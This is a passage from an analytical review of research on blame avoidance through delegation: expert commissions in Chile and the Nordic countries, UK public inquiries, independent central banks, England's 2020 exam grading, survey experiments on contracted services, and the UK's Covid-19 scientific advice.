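Research on Chile suggests that the risk also affects when presidents appoint experts. In *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, Carla Cisternas (2026) built a dataset of commissions from archives covering 1990 to 2022. She measured critical events with the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, a collection of billions of media records. She used logit models to estimate how far each factor raised or lowered the odds that the government appointed a commission.

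Governments used commissions more when the president's disapproval was high and when critical events were frequent, but less when the events were severe or prolonged. Cisternas argues that governments hand authority to experts when this offers some protection from blame, and hold back when the experts could do them more harm than good.

Her findings count against the idea that governments appoint commissions simply because they need help, since severe events should then lead to more commissions, not fewer. But presidents may appoint fewer after severe events because they have no time to wait for a report or think only immediate action will satisfy the public, rather than because they fear the experts. The link with disapproval is harder to explain by urgency, though an unpopular president may also have more problems that need expert attention.

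Denmark and Norway appoint commissions so routinely that blame for a particular crisis can explain only some of the appointments. *The politics of policy inquiry commissions* (Hesstvedt and Christiansen, 2021) counts more than 2,000 appointments in the two countries between 1971 and 2017. These commissions mostly prepare new policy instead of investigating disasters. Minority governments, coalitions and left-leaning governments appointed more commissions than other governments. The evidence only partly supported the hypothesis that governments appoint more commissions on issues prominent on the political agenda.

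The number of commissions correlated only weakly with the number of laws the parliaments passed (−0.05 in Denmark and 0.25 in Norway), so it was not just a by-product of lawmaking. The results differed somewhat between the countries, however, and one estimate was no longer statistically significant when Hesstvedt and Christiansen left out a single Norwegian government.

In both Chile and the Nordic countries, politically weak governments appointed more commissions, but they were weak in different ways. A Chilean president with poor approval ratings has to worry about public blame. A Danish or Norwegian minority government needs votes from other parties, and a coalition has to settle disagreements among its own members. A commission can give these Nordic governments time to compromise and provide a text that several parties can support. The parties then share responsibility before a decision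 is made, rather than deflecting blame after a failure, and the policy may well be better for it.

### Learning, accountability and what happens to the recommendations

The British government has described "preventing recurrence" as the main purpose of a public inquiry. Inquiries can also establish facts that victims have spent years trying to uncover, which many people value even if policy stays the same. When the Infected Blood Inquiry opened in 2018, Chris Smith, one of the victims, said there needed to be "some sort of accountability" (Nuffield Foundation, *Public inquiries*, 2026). Two-thirds of the public now expect inquiries to help with healing and remembrance, according to The Political Quarterly's digest of Flinders's article. An inquiry can do any of this even if a minister wants to avoid blame.

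Governments may accept an inquiry's recommendations without carrying them out. In 2014 a House of Lords committee reviewed the Inquiries Act, and the government accepted 33 of its recommendations. Flinders reports that the government never carried out 19 of these, or 58%. The committee was reviewing how inquiries work, not investigating a disaster, so this figure is a poor guide to how often governments carry out inquiries' recommendations overall.

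Witnesses to a second Lords committee, which reported in 2024, gave more serious examples. They said that acting on the 2001 inquiry into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary might have made the later deaths at Mid Staffordshire hospitals less likely. They also thought that making the changes recommended in 2013 by the inquest into the Lakanal House fire might have prevented the Grenfell Tower fire. Nobody can test such claims directly, and an inquest is not a public inquiry, but inquiries are supposed to prevent this kind of repeated failure. Flinders accepts that some inquiries have transformed policy, but considers them very much the exception.

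No law obliges British ministers to implement an inquiry's recommendations, so a minister can accept them on the day of publication, when attention is greatest, and let them lapse later. Westphal and Zajac's research describes similar behaviour by American firms that announced share buybacks and did not complete them. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, quoted in the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2025), says that victims and survivors do most of the work of getting recommendations implemented, and have to keep the press interested.

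A low implementation rate is weak evidence of why a minister appointed an inquiry. A minister may accept recommendations sincerely and then leave office, or the Treasury may refuse the money. A government that appointed an inquiry for cover may still carry out its proposals because it fears being blamed for a second disaster. A count of completed recommendations would also miss the slow changes in officials' thinking that Weiss described. Dwyer et al. (2020) point out that researchers have paid little attention to the period after an inquiry, when most learning would have to happen.

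The 2024 Lords committee proposed that a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament should check whether governments carry out the recommendations they accept, and publish the results online. In 2026 the Nuffield Foundation's paper proposed a Council of Inquiries that would review implementation and report to Parliament. Flinders doubts that ministers have much incentive to support this closer scrutiny. He expects that a committee monitoring accepted recommendations would soon want to question ministers about those they had rejected.

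## Handing decisions to arm's-length bodies

Ministers usually appoint an inquiry after something has gone wrong. If they want someone else to answer for a decision from the outset, they have to hand it to an arm's-length body. These public bodies, such as central banks and exam regulators, decide or advise under their own mandates, outside a minister's daily control. They employ experts, and a minister can cite their independence both as a reason to trust a decision and as a reason not to blame the government for it.

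### Strategies for avoiding blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) also describes how politicians who fear blame keep painful choices off the agenda, find a scapegoat, desert an unpopular position for a popular one, or pass the buck by making someone else decide. A politician who gives up a power can no longer take credit for using it well, but Weaver thought politicians would often accept that loss.

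*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sorts strategies for avoiding blame into three groups, according to what the officeholder changes. Presentational strategies try to change how the public sees a problem, through excuses, denials or arguments that short-term pain will bring long-term gain. Agency strategies limit the officeholder's formal responsibility, mostly by delegating. Policy strategies rely on rules that leave little discretion, so that an official who refuses a grant can point to the formula.

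A minister can use experts to deflect blame by quoting their report, letting their agency decide, or adopting a formula they designed. Delegation and formulas only work if they are in place before the trouble starts. Once a scandal has broken, officeholders can do little except manage how it is presented.

### Other reasons to delegate

When governments delegate a decision, they usually cite the new body's expertise, the need to make a promise more credible, or ministers' heavy workload, and they seldom mention blame. An independent central bank, which sets interest rates without needing the government's approval, is a useful test of these reasons.

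Setting interest rates takes forecasting skill, but a finance ministry can hire forecasters and keep the decision for itself. The need for expertise therefore better explains why a government would consult a central bank than why it would let the bank decide.

Economists usually defend independence as a way to make a commitment credible. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2%, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. Ministers facing an election then have a reason to cut interest rates, because the economy will grow faster for a while and the higher inflation will come later. Workers who see this coming will ask for 5% raises, and the country may end up with 5% inflation and no extra growth. Central bankers who don't face an election have less reason to break the promise, so people are more likely to believe it and accept 2%.

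Workload is a poor explanation for delegating to central banks, since setting rates takes only a few meetings a year. It explains much better why governments delegate to agencies that process tax returns or driving licences. Blame avoidance is a more plausible motive for central banks, because a rate rise raises payments on variable-rate mortgages and a finance minister may be glad to let someone else announce it.

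Researchers can partly separate these explanations by looking at what a government hands over and what it keeps. To make a promise credible, a government has to give up popular decisions along with unpopular ones and make the arrangement hard to reverse. A government that mainly wants cover would do better to delegate only the unpopular decisions and keep some private influence while stressing the body's independence in public. Overloaded ministers would probably delegate many small decisions, including those nobody resents. Ministers who want expertise would probably take specialist advice as readily on politically safe subjects as on risky ones. Where cabinet papers survive, they may be the best evidence, because they can show what ministers said before they delegated.

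Governments' motives for delegating are often ambiguous. In May 1997, days after winning a landslide, Britain's Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. It gave up the power to cut rates as well as raise them, which suggests that it wanted to reassure investors who associated Labour with inflation. But the Bank raised rates four times before the end of the year, and a government that foresaw this would also have had good reason to let the Bank take the blame.

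### Blame for European Union policies

Delegation may protect a government from blame even if the government delegated for other reasons. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023), in *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, observe that scholars had mostly assumed this protection without testing it. They suggest that delegation might shift blame, so that critics complain as much as before but about someone else, or obscure it, so that critics complain less overall.

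They expected the design of the delegation to determine which of these happens. If a body is independent of the government, ministers can plausibly deny responsibility for its decisions and the opposition will find it hard to contradict them, so blame should shift to the body. If the body is external, such as a private company or a foreign government, journalists and opposition parties will watch it less closely than they watch their own government, and it will probably publish less, so there should be less blame overall.

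The researchers tested this on two policies for which EU governments came to rely on different bodies. To support indebted eurozone countries, the governments lent money from May 2010 through funds that they largely controlled. After July 2012 they relied more on the European Central Bank (ECB), which is independent of them and announced that it was prepared to buy government bonds. To control the Mediterranean border, governments first relied on Frontex, an EU agency with little independence, and from February 2017 they increasingly supported the Libyan coast guard with money, equipment and training.

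For each arrangement, the researchers searched a year of coverage in two German, two French and two Austrian newspapers and the *Guardian*. In 348 articles they found 424 statements that held a named actor responsible for one of the policies.

| Period | Statements of blame | Aimed at EU governments | Aimed at the new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailouts, governments' own funds | 112 | 69 (62%) | 9 (8%), at the ECB |
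| Bailouts, after the ECB's announcement | 89 | 30 (34%) | 38 (43%), at the ECB |
| Borders, mainly Frontex | 164 | 63 (38%) | 2 (1%), at Libya |
| Borders, with the Libyan coast guard | 59 | 18 (31%) | 18 (31%), at Libya |

In the bailout case, the amount of blame did not change significantly, but much of it moved from governments to the ECB. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, was among the critics of the bank, and even some opposition politicians attacked it instead of their own government. In the border case, the total fell by almost two-thirds, while the governments' share stayed roughly the same. Ministers did not try to blame the Libyans, apparently because their opponents at home rarely raised the subject. (One passage of the article says that statements about governments fell from 47 to 15 in this case, not from 63 to 18, but the proportional drop is similar.)

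Both crises eased over time, which could also have reduced blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that this should have affected both cases in the same way, whereas total blame fell only in the Frontex case and the governments' share fell only in the bailout case. The reply is more convincing for the bailouts, since critics have no obvious reason to switch targets as a crisis fades. But one would expect total blame to fall when fewer people try to cross the sea. The article also gives both November 2014 and November 2015 as the start of the Frontex period, which affects the comparison because arrivals by sea peaked in October 2015.

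The bailout result shows that an independent body attracts blame when it acts, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of formal independence alone. The ECB had been independent since it opened in 1998, and in 2012 governments let it act to save the euro without passing a law giving it that job. The change was in who took the controversial decisions. The study also measures newspaper coverage, so survey experiments on delegated services are a more direct test of what voters think.

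### Two failures of school exams

Delegation gave ministers less protection from blame in two British exam failures that Hood and colleagues compared. In 2000 the Scottish Qualifications Authority, a single body that ran the country's exams, issued missing or incorrect results to about 16,700 candidates. In England in 2002, exam boards moved grade boundaries more than the official recommendations allowed, perhaps to avoid accusations that the exams had become too easy. Regrading gave 1,945 candidates better grades.

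England's education secretary, Estelle Morris, had more people to blame than the Scottish ministers. Several exam boards set the grades, and a regulator, the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, supervised them. Morris dismissed the regulator's head 45 days after results day, and he responded with damaging allegations about ministers' involvement. She resigned on day 71. The chief executive of Scotland's exam authority resigned on the third day, which left ministers without an obvious person to dismiss. No minister resigned, though the education minister moved to another post in a reshuffle.

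Two cases can't establish that delegation is useless, and Hood and colleagues acknowledge that the ministers' personalities may explain much of the difference between them. The English case does show a risk in sacking a regulator, who then has strong reason to describe what ministers did and can no longer be fired for it.

The researchers also scored each day's blame in six newspapers per country over about 100 days, and checked whether it changed after ministers responded. In Scotland, the ministers' responses had no detectable effect on the next day's coverage. In England, coverage got worse after two attempts at instant rebuttal and usually improved when Morris promised a remedy. *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, by Kuipers and Brändström, likewise concludes that denial is the most common strategy and the least effective. In survey experiments reported in Miller and Reeves's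 *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (2022), elected executives who accepted blame kept more public support than those who deflected it.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled summer exams for more than a million students in England because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had sent his department a paper on the alternatives. The UK Parliament's Education Committee reports that the paper concentrated on extra exam papers, delayed exams and calculated grades, and that Ofqual would have preferred to hold exams with social distancing.

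Williamson chose calculated grades and set out the policy in his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (Williamson, 2020), sent to Ofqual's chief regulator on 31 March. Schools would judge what their students would have achieved, and Ofqual would standardise these judgements across schools. He wanted the spread of grades to follow "a similar profile to that in previous years" as far as possible. Students could appeal over wrong data or errors in applying the process, but not against their teachers' judgement.

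The letter was a formal direction under a 2009 Act, which required Ofqual to have regard to government policy but not necessarily to follow it. Ofqual told the committee that it could have rejected the direction but went ahead because it thought this was best for students. It then consulted on the method. Williamson later told MPs that 89% of respondents had supported statistical standardisation, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the Commons debate, *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020).

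Schools submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students within each grade (FE News, 2020). Ofqual's model estimated how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, based mainly on the school's recent results and adjusted for its current students' earlier exam results. The exam boards then awarded those grades to students in rank order. Very small classes had too few past results for this to work, so their teachers' predictions counted for much more.

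If nobody at a school had recently earned an A in physics, Ofqual's model could give its best physics student a B, even if the teachers had confidently predicted an A. Any formula that kept the grade distribution from previous years would have had to downgrade some students. For example, if teachers predicted an A for 35 students in every 100, but only 25 in every 100 had earned one in previous years, ten would have to receive a lower grade than predicted. Williamson's instruction largely determined how many students were downgraded, and Ofqual's model determined which ones.

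Williamson was still defending the model on results day, 13 August. In the *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (Williamson, 2020), he wrote that he was confident the "vast majority" would get the grades they deserved, and he directed Ofqual to let schools appeal when a student had done better in a mock exam. Four days later, after widespread criticism, the government abandoned the standardised grades and let students have the grades their schools had predicted (UK Parliament, *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results*, 2020).

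Collier resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior official in Williamson's department, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted new leadership there. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". Williamson told the Commons on 1 September, in his *2020 Statement on the Education System*, that "the independent regulator Ofqual" had put the system in place. He was still education secretary the following February, when he wrote to a new chief regulator about using teachers' grades for 2021, according to the Department for Education's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021). Williamson lost his post in a reshuffle that September.

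Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised to students but disputed the minister's account. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reports that Taylor said Williamson had decided to use an algorithm, while Ofqual was responsible for its own decisions. Taylor thought it unlikely that anyone could have carried out the policy successfully. Billy Camden reported in the newspaper FE Week that Taylor called it a "fundamental mistake" to believe that the public would ever accept such grades.

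Ofqual did make serious choices of its own. Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, said Taylor had confirmed that Ofqual had the final say in developing the algorithm. In July the committee had warned that the model might be unfair to certain institutions, and asked Ofqual to publish it immediately. Ofqual published the details only on results day. The committee could not establish how much ministers knew about the implications of the design.

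Williamson kept his job while two officials lost theirs, but this does not prove that Ofqual's independence saved him. He could keep his job and still be blamed, and he had other protection. Kuipers and Brändström find that a strong enough political position shields officeholders from their past mistakes, and Johnson's government had won a majority of 80 seats eight months earlier. The majority can't be the whole explanation either, because Morris resigned from a government with an even larger one.

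Ofqual gave ministers less protection from blame than its legal status suggested. Governments could truthfully say that they did not control the ECB's bond purchases, but it was harder to argue that the grading system was Ofqual's. Williamson had specified in a published letter the kind of grades he wanted, he changed the appeals process on results day, and his government scrapped the standardised grades within a week.

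Ofqual's preference for holding exams became widely known only when Taylor gave evidence in September, too late to protect students or the regulator. If Ofqual had published its options paper in March, Williamson would have had to explain at the time why he was rejecting its advice, and Ofqual would have had a better defence in August.

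## Do voters blame politicians less when a task is delegated?

Survey experiments test voters' reactions more directly than resignations or newspaper coverage do. Researchers describe a failed service, vary who runs it, and ask participants how much the politicians are to blame. Most of these experiments concern ordinary services such as road repairs, and very few involve expert advice.

### Street maintenance in England

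Hood suggested that politicians could escape blame for a bad service by hiring a private contractor to run it. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues noted that nobody had tested this systematically, and did so with an online experiment on street maintenance. Of the 1,277 people who opened the survey, 1,000 passed a check that they were reading the instructions. They imagined living in a town where elected local politicians used taxes to fund street maintenance. After looking at three photographs of dangerously damaged roads, they rated the streets 8.57 out of 100 on average, so they did see the service as failing.

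Participants then read a short description of the service, supposedly from the council's website. The researchers assigned 250 people at random to each of four versions. One gave no information about who ran street maintenance. In the others, the politicians managed it from day to day, had delegated it to managers in a unit of the council, or had contracted it out to a private company. Each participant scored how far the local politicians were to blame for several aspects of the service, including its budget, its standards and the damage in the photographs, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The researchers averaged these scores.

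| Who ran the service | Average blame | Compared with no information | Compared with politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 | – | −5.2* |
| Politicians | 80.6 | +5.2* | – |
| Unit of the council | 76.4 | +1.0 | −4.2* |
| Private company | 77.9 | +2.5 | −2.7 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Participants blamed the politicians heavily whichever version they read. Blame was 5.2 points higher when participants were told that politicians ran the service than when they were not told who ran it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.8). Delegation to the council's own managers reduced blame by 4.2 points compared with management by politicians (0.5 to 7.8), about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not reduce it compared with no information. The experiment is better evidence that politicians are blamed more when they run a failing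 service themselves than that they are blamed less when they announce that someone else runs it.

How much this matters depends on what voters would otherwise know. The researchers checked the websites of 20 English local authorities. Sixteen described delegation within the council, and only one presented politicians as managing the streets from day to day. Most of these councils already had the arrangement that did best when compared with political management, and the experiment provides no reason to expect that they would gain from publicising it.

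James and colleagues concluded that delegating to public managers reduces blame and contracting with a private company does not. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The company reduced blame by 2.7 points compared with the politicians, which was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 6 points. With 250 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 5 points or more. The researchers acknowledge in a note that the two forms of delegation did not differ significantly. The result for the council unit would also lose its significance under a strict correction for comparing every pair of the four groups, while the result for the politicians would remain significant.

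They suggest that people may blame politicians for choosing a private company. In a British poll they cite, 40% of people were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, compared with 27% for charities and voluntary organisations. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it.

### Contractors and named officials

*A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants, in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out to a private company did help politicians avoid blame. Both studies suggest that people may blame politicians less if they learn that someone else runs the service. The results for private companies may differ less than they seem to, since the original estimate was in the same direction.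 The effects were typically weaker in East Asia, which the researchers had expected because of cultural differences.

American experiments mostly support the replication. The University of Kansas' *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (2023) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people, led by Zach Mohr, who teaches public administration there. Participants read about a death while prisoners were being moved, and blamed the government less if a contractor was in charge than if the corrections department was. They also blamed the government more if the victim was another prisoner rather than a civilian. Mohr thinks this is because people expect the government to have more control over what happens to prisoners. He calls the result on contractors "conclusive", which seems too strong because the survey covered only one kind of accident.

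Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found a similar reduction for public-private partnerships in a sample of more than 1,500 Americans. They also told some participants that citizens had helped to design the service. This reduced blame when the government provided the service itself, but not when it used a partnership. Consulting citizens is closer to taking advice than hiring a contractor is, so the reduction under direct provision is some of the best evidence that advice might protect a government from blame. The lack of a further reduction under partnerships suggests that the effects of such protections can't simply be added together.

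Contracting out a service can also reduce the blame a government receives for treating people unfairly. In a 2024 experiment by Hung and Porumbescu, 1,034 US residents judged who was responsible for an unequal service. They still held the government responsible, but a little less so if it had contracted the service out, and they shifted some responsibility to the contractor. Telling them that the inequality resulted from efforts to improve efficiency did not change how responsible they held the government.

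Marvel and Girth (2015), in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, tried to explain the effect by how much control people think politicians have. They expected people to blame political actors less for a private contractor's failures than for a public agency's. They also tested the length of the accountability chain, meaning the number of links between the politicians and the people who provide the service. The chain is longer, for example, when a mayor's department supervises a contractor than when the department does the work itself. They found only mixed support for their theory, so a minister cannot count on escaping more blame by adding another layer of officials.

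Naming an official may shift blame more effectively. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020) reports experiments with 1,105 American adults about failures in small-business loans and in inspections by the agriculture department. Identifying the administrator responsible tended to shift blame away from the incumbent politician and made participants more willing to vote for them. Most experiments on delegated services measure only blame, so the result on voting intentions is valuable, though the researchers claim only partial support for their theory. The findings may also help explain why ministers under pressure point to a named regulator instead of describing how the system works.

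Delegation can also reduce the credit politicians receive. In the survey experiment *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government*, people were less likely to connect services with local government when a private company delivered them, and this lowered their opinion of the government's performance. They were also more likely to blame the government for a contractor's failures than to praise it for the contractor's successes. A council that contracts out all its services might avoid a little blame but lose its chance of praise when services go well.

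A German experiment found a more favourable pattern for politicians. Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, showed 2,277 people figures in which citizens' satisfaction with street cleanliness was either improving or declining. Participants held the council's service unit highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayor less responsible, though more so for improvement than for decline. However, participants were readier to support sanctions than rewards, so the pattern was not purely a gain for mayors. Every participant judged a mayor and a service unit together, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge a mayor who had no unit to share responsibility with.

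Albrecht and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility, which comes from having controlled what happened, from functional responsibility, which comes from holding a position whose duties include preventing it. Delegating a task can remove much of a politician's causal responsibility but little of their functional responsibility, because voters elect a mayor to make sure someone keeps the streets clean. This would explain why politicians in the English experiment scored at least 75 for blame in every version.

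### Delegating to someone with no power

A legislator who wants to cut a popular benefit could set up an agency whose rules allow it only to make the cut. The legislator would still control the decision, so voters who looked for the person with real control would blame the legislator as much as if there were no agency.

Economists have studied how delegation affects blame using the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another player who has no say. In some versions, the first player can let an intermediary decide, and participants can deduct money to punish behaviour they think is bad. Players who delegated an unequal division were punished less, even when the intermediary could not choose an equal one.

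Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objected that these games may not measure blame, because they do not show whether players consider an unequal division wrong. He instead wrote short stories about legislators who delegated policy to administrative agencies, and asked readers directly how blameworthy each party was. Readers blamed the legislators significantly less when they acted through an intermediary that could not change the outcome than when they brought it about themselves.

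Of these experiments, Hill's is the most relevant to advice that a principal commissions to deflect blame. A review panel that may consider only how to carry out a policy resembles his powerless agency. But the agency formally made the decision, whereas a minister who receives a panel's report still has to announce the policy personally. Hill's readers may also have blamed the legislators less because the stories drew their attention to someone else. This effect would protect a minister less if an opponent were on television explaining who wrote the panel's instructions.

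The table sets out what the main experiments found about blame or responsibility.

| Experiment | Setting | What the researchers compared | Effect on politicians or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| James and colleagues | Street repairs, 1,000 people in England | Council unit and private company, each against politicians | Unit: 4.2 points less blame. Company: 2.7 points less, not significant |
| *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* | Same design, 3,600 people in the West, Hong Kong and South Korea | Delegation and contracting against other arrangements | Less blame with a private company, typically weaker in East Asia |
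| Marvel and Girth | Poor-quality public services | Agency or contractor, and a shorter or longer chain | Mixed |
| University of Kansas | Deaths in prisoner transport, over 1,000 people | Contractor against corrections department | Less blame with a contractor |
| Lee and Kim | Failed services, over 1,500 Americans | Partnership against government alone | Less blame with a partnership |
| Hung and Porumbescu | Unequal services, 1,034 Americans | Services contracted out or not | Some responsibility moves to the contractor |
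| *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* | Federal loans and inspections, 1,105 Americans | Responsible administrator identified or not | Less blame, and more willingness to vote for the incumbent |
| Hill | Legislators and agencies | Powerless intermediary against direct action | Significantly less blame |

### What the experiments leave out

Normaltown had no opposition party, and nobody told participants that the politicians had cut the contractor's budget or ignored its warnings. Real contractors and regulators often defend themselves, as Ofqual's chair did in 2020. Participants also learned from a neutral description who ran the service. A politician who gives the same information in an interview is making an excuse, and Miller and Reeves found that elected executives lost support when they deflected blame. Delegation may therefore reduce blame most for politicians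 who do not have to mention it themselves.

People in an experiment also learn facts that most voters never hear. The English researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention check, and the rest read the description immediately after seeing the damage. Outside the experiment, many residents do not know who repairs their roads. That lack of knowledge would weaken the effect of any arrangement that depends on voters knowing about it, but it would also protect politicians who manage a service without publicizing it.

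News coverage could make the protection stronger. Ruder (2014), in *Institutional Design and the Attribution of Presidential Control*, compared two American agencies that enforce the same policy but differ in how far the president controls them. News stories about the agency under presidential control contained more political material linking it to the president, and Ruder found in an experiment that this material led people to think the president had more control. An independent agency may therefore protect a president partly because journalists write about it differently. An experiment that gives people only a short description of road repairs cannot detect this effect. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues also found that governments received a smaller share of the blame in media coverage when they had delegated to an independent body. However, Ruder's experiment measured perceived control,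 and people may think a president controls an agency without blaming the president for its mistakes.

Party loyalty probably also affects blame more in real politics than in an invented town. James and colleagues cite research by Malhotra and Kuo on Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. People who learned officials' parties tended to blame those from the opposite party. Committed opponents of a government may dismiss an agency's involvement as an excuse, and the government's supporters may not blame it anyway. Delegation would then protect politicians mainly from blame by voters without strong loyalties, who can still decide a close election.

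For a minister who hopes expert advice will deflect blame, the largest gap in this evidence is that nearly all the experiments vary who delivers a service, not who gave advice about it. If people assign blame according to control, as Marvel and Girth supposed, advisers should protect a minister less than contractors do, because the minister can still reject their advice. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's finding that appointing a judge-led inquiry did not change the health minister's share of the blame is consistent with this, although an inquiry begins after the failure. Hill's results with a powerless intermediary and Lee and Kim's with citizen designers point the other way, but neither case is close enough to expert advice to settle the question.

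### Elections under independent central banks

Voters tend to reward governments when the economy does well and punish them when it does badly, a pattern political scientists call economic voting. An independent central bank takes some control of the economy away from ministers. If voters notice this, the state of the economy should affect the government's vote share less in countries where the bank is more independent.

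Kim (2020), in *The Political Economy of Macroeconomic Policy*, tested this with election surveys from 38 countries between 1996 and 2016, looking at unemployment, growth, and voters' own opinions of the economy. Central bank independence significantly weakened the link between economic performance and support for the government. Kim argues that independence makes it less clear who is responsible, so voters become less able or less willing to hold ministers to account.

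This comes closest to showing that delegation changes real votes, though the surveys record what people said about their vote. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because countries did not get independent central banks at random. Kim controlled for political conditions and for globalisation, which also limits what governments can do about the economy, but some other difference between countries could still explain the result. Central bank laws rarely change, so there are few chances to compare a country before and after a reform.

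Weaker economic voting also doesn't necessarily help incumbents. In an invented example, a government gains 4 percentage points of the vote in a boom and loses 6 in a recession. If central bank independence halved both effects, the government would do 3 points better in a recession but 2 points worse in a boom. If booms and recessions were equally common, independence would gain it an average of half a point per election. A finance minister who expects a recession would benefit from this protection, but one who is confident about the economy might prefer to keep control of interest rates.

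Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, looked directly at whether leaders won re-election. They used 91 national elections in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998, and compared them with measures of central bank independence from the 1970s. Their overall index of independence was only weakly related to re-election. Two of its components pointed in opposite directions:

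- Leaders were more likely to win again where the bank had a stricter mandate to keep prices stable. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election.
- Leaders were less likely to win again where the government had less say in appointing the central banker, though this result was not statistically significant in all of their estimates. In the countries that later shared the euro's monetary policy, an increase of one standard deviation went with a 15 percentage point lower chance.

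A simple theory of blame shifting could explain the first result, because a minister can say that the law obliges the bank to fight inflation. It has trouble explaining the second, since a government that did not choose the central banker should find it easier to disown the bank's decisions. Dziuda and Pflueger explain the first result differently. In their model, voters choose between an incumbent whose competence they can judge and a challenger whose competence they cannot. Voters expect a weak incumbent to cause inflation, and a strict central bank limits that damage. The same bank will do less to cushion unemployment if the challenger turns out badly. Cautious voters therefore become more willing to keep a mediocre government, even if they blame it as much as before.

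Dziuda and Pflueger then checked what happened after 1999, when the euro gave countries with very different central bank laws a common monetary policy. Leaders' chances of re-election rose more where the mandate for stable prices had tightened more. Many other reforms accompanied the euro, and Dziuda and Pflueger do not present these findings as causal. Their data do not show whether voters blamed ministers less or valued what the central bank did for them.

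### How much protection to expect

Delegating an ordinary public service probably reduces the blame politicians receive, but only slightly. In the English experiment, politicians who delegated road repairs to their managers received about 95% as much blame as hands-on politicians. The replication and most of the American experiments also found less blame for politicians or governments when someone else provided the service, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable. Its size is not reliable because it varies with the country and the type of provider, and because the benefit in England disappeared when participants had no information about who was in charge. The experiments provide no comparable estimate for expert advice.

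A 4-point reduction in blame could still help a politician. James and colleagues argue that people usually complain or vote against a politician only when they are very dissatisfied, so a small reduction from a high level may keep some of them below that threshold. They didn't measure whether any participant would have changed their vote. Earlier research shows that incumbents in English local elections lose votes when services perform badly. James and colleagues propose testing for an effect on votes by checking whether those losses differ between councils that run their services in different ways.

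## “Following the science”: British ministers and their Covid-19 advisers

In spring 2020 British ministers made the decisions on Covid-19 themselves, but repeatedly told the public that they were "following the science". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, whose terms of reference Boris Johnson set while he was prime minister, examined what the scientists had advised and how ministers used their advice. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, published her findings on 20 November 2025 in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025).

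### How advice reached ministers

The government assembles the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) afresh for each crisis. Between January 2020 and February 2022 it met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it, with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England and the government's main medical adviser, as co-chair. Subgroups covered subjects such as modelling the epidemic and predicting how people would behave. SAGE's job was to summarise the science, and ministers had to weigh it against jobs, schooling and personal freedom.

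Ministers could read SAGE's minutes, which set out an agreed view, and Vallance and Whitty briefed them in person. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling subgroup, told the Inquiry that this gave policymakers too narrow a choice of options. Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, defended presenting an agreed view because he thought a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe and then rely on a single scientist. Hallett judged that the approach worked on balance, but wanted future minutes to state levels of confidence and explain the uncertainties. Vallance and Whitty tried to describe the range of opinion in their briefings, but this helped only the people who attended.

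The scientists rarely learned what became of their advice. Vallance and Whitty did not report discussions inside government back to SAGE. This protected its members from political pressure, but Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural subgroup, said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE had affected. The public knew even less at first. The government released the first SAGE papers on 20 March 2020 and the minutes only on 29 May. There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, so economic advice came mainly from the Treasury, and the government did not publish it.

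Even ministers who saw the advice did not always understand it. In notes he made at the time, Vallance described Johnson as "bamboozled" in May, and in July as unable to grasp doubling times (how long an epidemic takes to double in size). Doubling times determine how much infections grow while a government waits. For example, infections that double every three and a half days quadruple in a week.

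### The first lockdown

SAGE first met on 22 January 2020, when the policy was to contain the virus. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the scientists had not advised changing the policy because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading, according to the BBC's report on the findings (Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*). Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

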